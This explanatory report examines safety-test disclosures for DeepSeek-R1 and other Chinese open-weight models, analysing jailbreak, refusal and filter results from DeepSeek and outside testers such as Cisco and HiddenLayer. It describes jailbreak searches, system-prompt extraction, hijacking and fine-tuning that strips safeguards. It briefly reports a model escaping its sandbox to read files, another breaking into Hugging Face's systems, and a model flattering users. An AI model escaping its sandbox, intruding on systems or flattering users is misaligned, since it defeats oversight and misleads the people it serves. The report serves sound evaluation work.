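# Safety testing disclosures for DeepSeek-R1 and other Chinese open-weight AI models

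## Open weights, safety tests and what developers publish

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code and, when connected to tools, can also carry out tasks on a computer as agents. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the label is loose, because developers usually keep the training data and code private. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, run only on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers use them through an app or a programming interface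 (API).

Chinese companies now supply a large share of open-weight models. Many of them started by building on Llama, the open-weight model of the US company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in written steps before it answers), and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. By August 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count that Hall cites. The count covers only OpenRouter, so it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

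Six developers matter most for what follows:

- DeepSeek makes R1 and the V series of general models.
- Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot AI, also of Beijing, makes Kimi. Its Kimi K3 of July 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters and within a day had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts.
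- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen, one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes video and speech models as well as language models.
- Xiaomi, best known for phones, makes the MiMo models.

None of these companies has to keep releasing its models' weights. Baidu, the search company, used to keep its models closed but has since released the weights of some of its flagships. Alibaba has recently become less open. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that it released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, in the weeks after China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

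### Four kinds of safety test

"Safety-tested" can mean at least four things, and a model may do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

The simplest safety test is a refusal test. A tester asks for something harmful, such as instructions for making an illegal drug, and a person or another model judges whether the reply helps. Careful developers also test harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would pass the first test but be useless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results for both. The model rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances.

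A jailbreak test starts from the same drug request and adds an adversary. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and the tester wants to know how often the refusal gives way. The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour ÷ all attempts

If a tester makes 200 attempts and the grader counts 50 forbidden answers, the rate is 25%. That rate depends on which requests the tester chose, how strong the attacks were, how strict the grader was and what counted as one attempt, which is the easiest factor to overlook. Suppose a single message gets through 5% of the time and tries are independent. An attacker who can send 20 messages then has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A tester would therefore report 5% for this model if each message counted as an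 attempt, but about 64% if each attacker did. Rates from different laboratories are rarely a sound basis for ranking models unless the set-ups match.

A related attack on agents is agent hijacking, which many developers call prompt injection. Someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, hoping to divert it from its user's task. Because the user is innocent, a good score for refusing users' harmful requests is weak evidence that the agent will resist hijacking.

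Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do in areas such as cyberattack, biology or escaping control, regardless of whether it would normally refuse. Anthropic uses the term CB-1 for a model that could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the higher level, CB-2, when it can stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. If an ordinary released model scores low on such a test, it may only have refused to take part. For some of these tests, developers therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

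The remaining kind, often called an alignment test, checks whether a model acts against its instructions when nobody is attacking it. During outside testing, for example, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed computing environment it was supposed to work in, and read files beyond it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the incident as low in severity. Developers also look for such behaviour in large sets of simulated scenarios. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 through nearly 2,000 and found that it tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026). The company warned that the model often seems to suspect it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. That warning applies to every alignment test.

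Opus 5.5's safety results also differ widely between tests. The model has the best result of any on Anthropic's behavioural audit, but when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A developer that published either result alone would give a very partial picture.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

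Those "extra safeguards" involve a second distinction that matters in these cases, between model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the model, so they are included in the weights. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a hosting service runs around a model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which is for vetted customers, has looser ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, with Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and runs a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they take effect.

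Arrangements like these depend on the developer controlling the computer that runs the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens without that control, starting with filters. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and responsible hosts may well use it, but anyone who runs the model privately can switch it off with trivial effort.

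Trained refusals are slightly harder to remove. They are stored in the model's parameters, which anyone with a copy can change by fine-tuning, meaning further training on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. Researchers have found that even fine-tuning for innocent purposes can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. People have also deliberately fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. Closed models are also vulnerable, since several of the experiments they cite succeeded using fine-tuning services sold by closed developers, but those developers can monitor how the services are used.

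A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It could publish a corrected version, but it could neither make users install it nor stop existing copies from running. It also cannot check who uses those copies, watch for misuse or cut off an abuser.

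A jailbreak result from a developer's own app may partly reflect the app's filters, and the same weights could do worse on another server. A refusal score for the weights alone describes the model before anyone has altered it. Dangerous-capability tests matter more for an open model, because they indicate what a user could get from it once the refusals are removed. A test of the model after a determined attempt to strip its safeguards would be better still, and Casper and colleagues list this kind of testing among the field's open technical problems.

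Before release, developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous ability for anyone to unlock. The evidence that this works is mixed. In some studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, while another found it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The effects of filtering out whole scientific fields seem to last better than those of filtering for toxicity. It is unclear how well filtering could work in cybersecurity, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Chinese companies are nonetheless trying something similar. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

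Open release also has safety benefits. Outsiders can study the weights directly, and R1 gave independent researchers a model near the frontier to work on. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox it runs in. He is probably right about agents. With open weights, though, whoever deploys the model makes those choices and needs to know what the developer found in safety tests.

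### What a full system card contains

Developers usually publish such findings in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its safety tests, safeguards and known risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, is a reasonable yardstick for disclosure. It starts with the risks that the company regards as potentially catastrophic (chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment) and gives a verdict on each. It then covers cyberattack abilities, how well the filters resist jailbreaks, and refusals, with separate results for child safety, mental health, elections and political bias. The card includes unfavourable results. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A section on agents covers malicious use and hijacking. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and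 Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, is more than 200 pages long. It covers the same topics, then gives a long alignment assessment in which Anthropic reviews training data, monitors the model's use inside the company, examines its internal workings and looks for deliberate underperformance on tests. The final chapters cover the model's possible welfare and its capabilities. Throughout, Anthropic states which configuration of the model it tested.

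Other developers divide the material differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks, and preventing agents from accidentally destroying data.

A card of this length is still largely a company's account of its own product. Anthropic ran most of the Fable and Mythos tests in-house. For Opus 5.5 it brought in outside evaluators, including METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had API access for ten business days, used five tasks in its capability testing and focused on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic has since published a card for a newer model, Mythos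 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons but complained that, although the card gives the scores, nobody outside the company can tell what score would have crossed the CB-2 line.

A safety disclosure is a published safety-test result tied to a named model. A general statement that a company tests its models does not qualify. The research firm SemiAnalysis used much the same definition when it found such results for 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. DeepSeek states in a general document on its models and training that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). That may be true, since companies can test without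 publishing the results. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. On SemiAnalysis's reading, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.

A missing result is therefore weak evidence that a company did no testing. But outsiders cannot tell whether the developer tested and found no problems, or found one and released the model anyway. The developer of a closed model can act on unpublished findings by tightening a filter or withdrawing the service. Once a model's weights are public, hosts and users have to add filters themselves, and they may never see the findings.

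## What DeepSeek disclosed about R1, in January and September 2025

DeepSeek published two accounts of R1 almost eight months apart. The first, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), appeared with the weights in January and gives no safety-test results. In September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), all members of the DeepSeek team, published a peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement contains a safety report of about eleven pages, in which DeepSeek says that R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak attempts when it ran without the company's filter.

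### The January paper

The January paper covers training a model to reason and mentions safety only briefly. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. For mathematics and code, simple rules can check whether an answer is right. Harm is harder to check by rule, so in the last of R1's four training stages DeepSeek used reward models, separate models that score answers according to human preferences.

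For helpfulness, the reward models scored only the final summary that R1 gives the user. For harmlessness, they scored the whole response, including the written reasoning. That was sensible for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs R1 can read its reasoning. But DeepSeek did not explain what it counted as harmful, how many prompts it used or how far R1's behaviour changed. It gave the number of prompts only in January 2026, when it reported in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* that the training set for the safety reward model had 106,000 labelled prompts.

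The only effect of safety training that DeepSeek measured in January was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7%, against 68.0% for V3, DeepSeek's earlier general model. DeepSeek attributed the drop mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after safety training, and said that R1 could have scored over 70% without it. DeepSeek did not say which questions R1 refused or why answering them would be unsafe. The result is evidence that safety training changed R1's behaviour, but not that it made R1 less dangerous.

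DeepSeek released seven other models with R1, and none of them went through the harmlessness stage. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, using only rewards for correct answers and the right format. The other six are smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 sample answers. It collected these samples before R1's harmlessness stage and gave the distilled models no reinforcement learning. They may have retained some safety behaviour from the original models, or gained some from V3 material among the samples. DeepSeek did not test for this and reported only their results in mathematics, science and coding. The distilled models have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1, so they are also the easiest for people to run on their own machines.

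R1's own results cover 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, instruction following, coding, mathematics and Chinese. None of them tests refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or agent hijacking, dangerous capabilities, or alignment. DeepSeek ended the paper with a list of R1's limitations, which includes weak function calling, language mixing, sensitivity to prompt phrasing and little progress over V3 in software engineering, but not misuse.

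### The filter around DeepSeek's service

The September safety report begins with a safeguard that the January paper omitted, the "risk control system" that DeepSeek runs around R1 in its own service. The system first compares each user message with a list of keywords and marks the conversation as potentially unsafe if it finds a match. It then sends the marked conversation to V3, with instructions to check R1's answer against 11 safety standards, and uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

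DeepSeek published these instructions in full. Several of the standards cover dangers such as weapons, drugs, hacking and self-harm. Others cover bad advice, such as false medical claims and unverified tips on risky investments. The standards on public order require answers to comply with local policies and laws, and prohibit denying existing regulations or teaching users to bypass network restrictions. DeepSeek's service may therefore refuse a question to prevent harm or to comply with local rules, and a refusal rate does not distinguish between the two.

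If a message contains none of the words on DeepSeek's keyword list, V3 does not review the exchange, however harmful the answer. DeepSeek describes the list as comprehensive but did not print it.

DeepSeek reported many of its results both with and without the filter. For other companies' models it reported one figure, which covers the model and any filters its maker runs. Comparing filtered R1 with Claude is therefore roughly a comparison of two services. Comparing unfiltered R1 with Claude is less even, but it is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to download R1 or pay for access to a closed model.

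### Public benchmarks

DeepSeek first compared R1 with other models on six public safety benchmarks:

- Simple Safety Tests asks for help with plainly harmful things, such as scams and suicide.
- BBQ looks for social bias in answers.
- Anthropic Red Team uses attacks that Anthropic's testers wrote against its own models.
- XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a nervous model might refuse.
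- Do-Not-Answer covers 61 specific types of risk.
- HarmBench has sections on ordinary harmful requests, copyright, requests that depend on context, and images.

DeepSeek ran the last two tests itself. It took the other scores from HELM, an independent evaluation platform, in April 2025. Higher scores mean a safer model, and figures in brackets are for the model without DeepSeek's filter.

| Benchmark | R1 | R1, reasoning hidden | V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B |
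|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Safety Tests | 97.5 | 98.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| BBQ | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 92.1 | 97.3 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 96.2 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| XSTest | 95.3 | 94.4 | 97.1 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 94.8 | 93.7 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 90.6 | 95.9 |
| HarmBench | 89.3 (35.0) | 96.3 (58.0) | 96.0 (67.0) | 83.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 83.0 |
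| Average | 95.0 (85.9) | 96.0 (89.7) | 96.3 (91.5) | 94.6 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |

DeepSeek concluded that R1 is about as safe as other leading models. That is fair on the first five benchmarks, but they hardly distinguish between models, since every model in the table averages between 95.6% and 97.8% across the five. HarmBench is the exception. R1 scores 89.3% with the filter, ahead of Claude and o1, partly because DeepSeek counted every automatic refusal by a filter as a safe answer. R1 scores 35.0% without the filter, by far the lowest figure in the table.

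DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score of 35.0% to questions about intellectual property. It gives the example of a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 failed to refuse. DeepSeek didn't say how many of the failures involved copyright. If most did, they would be embarrassing but not very dangerous. But copyright is only one of the benchmark's sections, and it would have to account for most of a 65% failure rate. R1's results on DeepSeek's own questions, which cover a much wider range of subjects, also point to a broader weakness.

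Hiding R1's reasoning from the grader raised the unfiltered HarmBench score from 35.0% to 58.0%. In roughly a quarter of cases, the unsafe material seems to have been in the reasoning and not in the final answer. The harmlessness stage was supposed to cover the reasoning too. An app can hide the reasoning from its users, but someone running the weights sees all of it.

DeepSeek also switched HarmBench graders, from a smaller model that it found unreliable to a version of GPT-4o. That was probably an improvement, but it means these scores are not directly comparable with HarmBench results from elsewhere.

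### DeepSeek's own questions, in two languages and then fifty

For its in-house test, DeepSeek divided unsafe content into four categories (discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical issues) and 28 subcategories. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. A safe answer had to address the question and point out the risks. DeepSeek compared a sample of the labels with human judgments and found over 95% agreement.

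Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-4o came next at 22.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 10.7%. The filter reduced R1's rate to 8.5%, slightly lower than Claude's and o1's, but raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. Claude refused only 3.6% of the questions. Up to 5% of the labels may be wrong, which makes small differences between the leading systems meaningless but could not explain R1's drop from 25.2% to 8.5%.

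Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, worse than every other model in the comparison. DeepSeek's comment that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on these questions is true of the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of them. Unfiltered R1 also had the worst result on harmful behaviour, a category that includes physical injury, threats and invasions of privacy, with 32.5% of its answers unsafe.

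DeepSeek next translated the questions into 50 languages, using the whole set for widely used languages and a sample for the rest. This produced 9,330 questions, or under 200 per language on average, so small differences between languages mean little. Each safe answer earned five points, each refusal four and each unsafe answer none:

safety score = (5 × safe answers + 4 × refusals) ÷ (5 × all answers)

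R1 scored 85.9% with the filter, not far behind Claude's 88.3%. Without it, R1 scored 74.2%, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%. DeepSeek took this as evidence that even the downloadable version has a "moderate level of safety". That description seems generous, since a system that refused every question would score 80% under the scoring rule.

R1's safety scores were fairly even across languages. DeepSeek treated any score below 60% as high-risk, and R1 had none that low, even without the filter. Its scores ranged from 66.8% in Vietnamese to 84.1% in Urdu. GPT-4o scored below 60% in Tibetan and Amharic, and V3 did so in Somali.

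### Jailbreaks, with and without the filter

All of these tests used direct questions. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek assembled 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with questions from the in-house set. GPT-4o again labelled the answers, using grading instructions that DeepSeek had adapted to spot manipulation. The figures below are percentages of all answers.

| System | Unsafe, direct question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, direct question | Refused, jailbreak |
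|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |

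At the measured rates, if an attacker made 1,000 attempts of this kind against DeepSeek's own service, it would refuse 873, answer 84 safely and give 43 unsafe answers. If the attacker then downloaded the weights and repeated the attempts on the same model without the service's filter, R1 would refuse 19, answer 122 safely and give 859 unsafe answers, about 20 times as many.

The 4.3% is almost irrelevant to someone who downloads R1, because it describes R1 combined with a keyword list and a second large model, neither of which comes with the download. For a company that runs the weights alone behind a customer chatbot, the 85.9% is the figure to plan around. The 4.3% may be optimistic even for DeepSeek's own service, because DeepSeek did not report testing any attacks designed specifically to beat the filter.

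The filtered service gave a smaller share of unsafe answers to jailbreaks (4.3%) than to direct questions (8.5%). DeepSeek does not explain why. Perhaps jailbreak prompts, which tend to be long and lurid, are more likely to contain a listed keyword. The drawback was that the service refused nearly nine out of ten of these prompts.

The questions underlying the 85.9% unsafe rate include family ethics, academic dishonesty and superstition as well as violence and cybercrime, and a bad answer on any of them counts the same. The figure therefore does not show how often R1 gave dangerous instructions, such as how to make a bomb. DeepSeek did not break the jailbreak results down by subject or grade how much practical help an unsafe answer gave. It also did not repeat the test with R1's reasoning hidden, so it is unclear how many failures were in the final answers.

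DeepSeek concluded from the jailbreak results that open models face more severe problems than closed ones, because people who run them locally have no risk control system. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) likewise presented the particular vulnerability of open-source systems as the main finding. Missing filters are a real problem, but they do not explain why R1 did so much worse than V3. Both models were built from the same base model, DeepSeek tested both without a filter, and V3's unsafe rate was 36.4%. Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, had a rate of 29.7%, about the same as GPT-4o's, although any filter on the service DeepSeek used would have lowered its rate.

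DeepSeek's process for turning its base model into R1 probably made R1 much easier to jailbreak. Reasoning training is the most likely cause, since it is the main difference between R1 and V3, but DeepSeek did not run an experiment to confirm this, such as testing R1 before and after each training stage. A finished product that reasons can still produce few unsafe answers, as OpenAI's o1 did for only 12.1% of the jailbreaks, though it refused most of the rest. DeepSeek presumes that o1 relies on its own strict filters, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the result is due to the model itself.

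### DeepSeek's warning and its advice

In the ethics statement of the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek warns that jailbreaks can draw dangerous content out of the model and that further fine-tuning could weaken a public model's built-in protections. It rates the safety of R1 on its own as moderate. That rating is defensible for direct questions, where R1's results were close to GPT-4o's, but hard to reconcile with R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks, which was almost three times GPT-4o's.

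The supplement also advises developers who build services on R1 to add a risk control system like DeepSeek's and to adjust the safety standards to suit the service. The printed instructions make this easier, but a deployer still has to write its own keyword list and supply a model to do the review. DeepSeek uses V3, which is as large as R1. A small company might choose a cheaper model, but DeepSeek gives no figures for how well the system would work with a weaker reviewer.

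The advice also came late for anyone who had deployed R1 in January. DeepSeek did some of the testing after the release. It collected the HELM scores in April, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models it compared with R1, only came out in February. DeepSeek may have had earlier results from its in-house questions, which it says it built to monitor the model's safety, but the report gives no date for them. So it is unclear whether DeepSeek knew about the jailbreak weakness when it released the weights. Outside testers found similar problems early in 2025, months before DeepSeek published its own figures.

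### What peer review added

DeepSeek added clarifications about R1's training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that rigorous peer review helps to verify a model's validity and usefulness, and that other companies should also submit to it. Security Boulevard called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. In this respect DeepSeek went further than its American competitors, whose system cards do not normally undergo peer review at a journal.

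Peer reviewers can ask for missing details and challenge interpretations, but they do not usually run the model again, so peer review is not an independent test. DeepSeek chose the questions, wrote the grading instructions and reported the results. Its safety report describes the 1,120 questions and 2,232 templates without printing them, so a reader could not repeat the main tests from the report alone. One critic, who published a commentary on the paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, faults it for "limited safety evaluations". *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about the commentary, also lists unclear training data and unresolved questions about who is accountable for the model's output.

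The largest gap is in dangerous-capability testing. The in-house questions include drugs, terrorism and cybercrime, but they test whether R1 will give an unsafe answer, not whether the answer would work. None of the tests measures whether R1 could help a novice make a biological weapon, or find and exploit a flaw in real software. DeepSeek's jailbreak results suggest that R1's refusals are easy to overcome, but the company published no estimate of how dangerous the model is when it doesn't refuse.

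DeepSeek also left out tests for agent hijacking and alignment. It warned that fine-tuning could undo R1's protections but reported no experiment showing how much fine-tuning that would take or how R1 behaves afterwards. The safety tables cover only R1 and V3. DeepSeek had released R1-Zero and the six distilled models without the harmlessness stage, and it still had not published safety results for them.

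## Company and university tests of R1 in early 2025

Within two weeks of R1's release, outside testers found it easy to jailbreak. The best-known finding is from the networking company Cisco, which reported on 31 January 2025 that its researchers had got R1 to comply with every harmful request they tried. Other security companies and several research groups tested R1 in the following weeks and reported rates of unsafe answers from 0% to 100%.

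### Cisco's 50 requests

The researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, and from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public benchmark that DeepSeek later used. For each request, software searched for a jailbreak that worked on R1. The team set R1's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero so that others could repeat the result. Software then checked for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. Cisco put the total cost at less than $50.

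In the news article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) wrongly described the 50 prompts as common jailbreaks. They were ordinary harmful requests, and the software had to find jailbreaks for them. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to his request for comment.

Cisco ran the same test on five other models. The attack success rates below come from ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim*, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. ITPro gives 26% for Claude, but SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a range of 36% to 96% for the four models other than R1 and o1. The other three all scored well above 36%, so 36% is almost certainly Claude's rate. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts.

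| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 50 | 92.9–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 48 | 86.3–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 43 | 73.3–94.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 32 | 49.2–77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 | 22.9–50.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 26% | 13 | 14.6–40.3% |

The attack succeeded on all 50 requests to R1, so its true success rate is probably between about 93% and 100%. If the true rate were 93%, the chance of 50 successes in 50 attempts would be 0.93⁵⁰, or less than 3%, and it would be even smaller at lower rates. This estimate applies only to HarmBench requests and this attack. A different set of requests or a weaker attack could give a very different rate.

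The sample is large enough to show a difference between R1 and o1-preview, but not between R1 and Llama, which resisted only two requests. It is much too small to support conclusions about particular subjects. ITPro reports that Claude was especially weak on cybercrime, with an attack success rate of 87.5%, but that figure could come from seven successes in eight requests.

The 100% is the share of requests for which Cisco's software found at least one jailbreak, not the share of messages that succeeded. Cisco did not report how many tries each request took, so R1 may have refused many times before complying. Cisco also did not grade the answers for accuracy or detail. It counted an affirmative answer as a success, so vague or mistaken instructions for making a weapon would count as much as working ones.

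Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". ITPro pointed out that there was no direct evidence for this. The comparison figures do not support it either, since Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1, and the reasoning model o1-preview did best. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into safety training than OpenAI did, but Cisco's test could not show that.

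Cisco had a commercial interest in the result. It based the test on a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product, and it used the findings to recommend that companies buy safeguards from third parties. That isn't a reason to dismiss the numbers. Cisco also published results for American models that were nearly as bad as R1's, but the summary at the top of its post gives an attack success rate only for R1.

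### Unit 42, HiddenLayer and other security firms

Palo Alto Networks and HiddenLayer, which also sell security products, published tests of DeepSeek's models at about the same time. Neither gave a success rate.

In *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, tried three known types of jailbreak on one of the distilled models, not the full R1. The model refused a direct request for a phishing email, but when jailbroken it produced phishing emails, malicious code and instructions for an incendiary device. Unit 42 reported high bypass rates but did not say how many attempts it made or how many failed. It assumed that the versions DeepSeek hosts would respond in the same way, which looks doubtful now that DeepSeek has described the filter around its own service.

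Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, said that DeepSeek was more vulnerable to jailbreaking than other models and that his team had broken its safeguards much faster, according to Tech Monitor. Unit 42's write-up contains no checkable comparison with another model, though he may well have been right.

HiddenLayer tested R1 by hand and with its own automated attack software. To its surprise, a jailbreak about two years old, which most newer models resist, still worked on R1. HiddenLayer also made R1 reveal the hidden instructions that an operator gives it, and diverted it from its assigned task. It advised companies not to use R1 in any live product, even if they ran the model on their own computers, until security researchers had examined it further. HiddenLayer's examples show that these attacks were possible, but not how often they would work.

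HiddenLayer's manual tests also found political refusals that depended on the language of the prompt. R1 would not discuss Tiananmen Square when asked in English, but gave its location when asked in Chinese. In some cases, R1 discussed a censored subject in its written reasoning and then declined to answer.

According to Tech Monitor, another vendor, Enkrypt AI, reported that R1 was eleven times more likely than o1 to generate harmful output and 3.5 times more likely to produce material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These ratios mean little without the underlying rates, since an elevenfold difference could be 1% against 11% or 8% against 88%.

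Tech Monitor also describes tests by the Wall Street Journal in which R1 handled direct requests better than jailbreaks, as it had in Unit 42's tests. R1 refused to describe the Holocaust as a hoax and referred users who asked about suicide to emergency hotlines. But when jailbroken, it produced antisemitic propaganda and a plan for a bioweapon attack. The newspaper's examples do not show whether that plan would have worked.

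### Research papers in English and Chinese

The academic papers used much larger samples and reported results for direct requests and attacks separately. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with V3, OpenAI's o3-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 that DeepSeek made from that Llama model. The team works at two University of California campuses and Cisco Research, and Cisco partly funded the project. GPT-4o judged almost all the answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model behaved unsafely.

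| Test and number of cases | R1 | V3 | Distilled R1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies (5,694) | 48.4 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 47.1 | 29.9 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks (377) | 92.6 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 72.9 | 19.1 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code (500) | 50.4 | 17.8 | 56.8 | 29.6 | 4.6 |
| Phishing a simulated victim (200) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 5.0 |
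| Jailbreaks (810) | 73.9 | 84.6 | 74.6 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| Prompt injection (251) | 40.2 | 34.3 | 39.0 | 25.1 | 15.5 |

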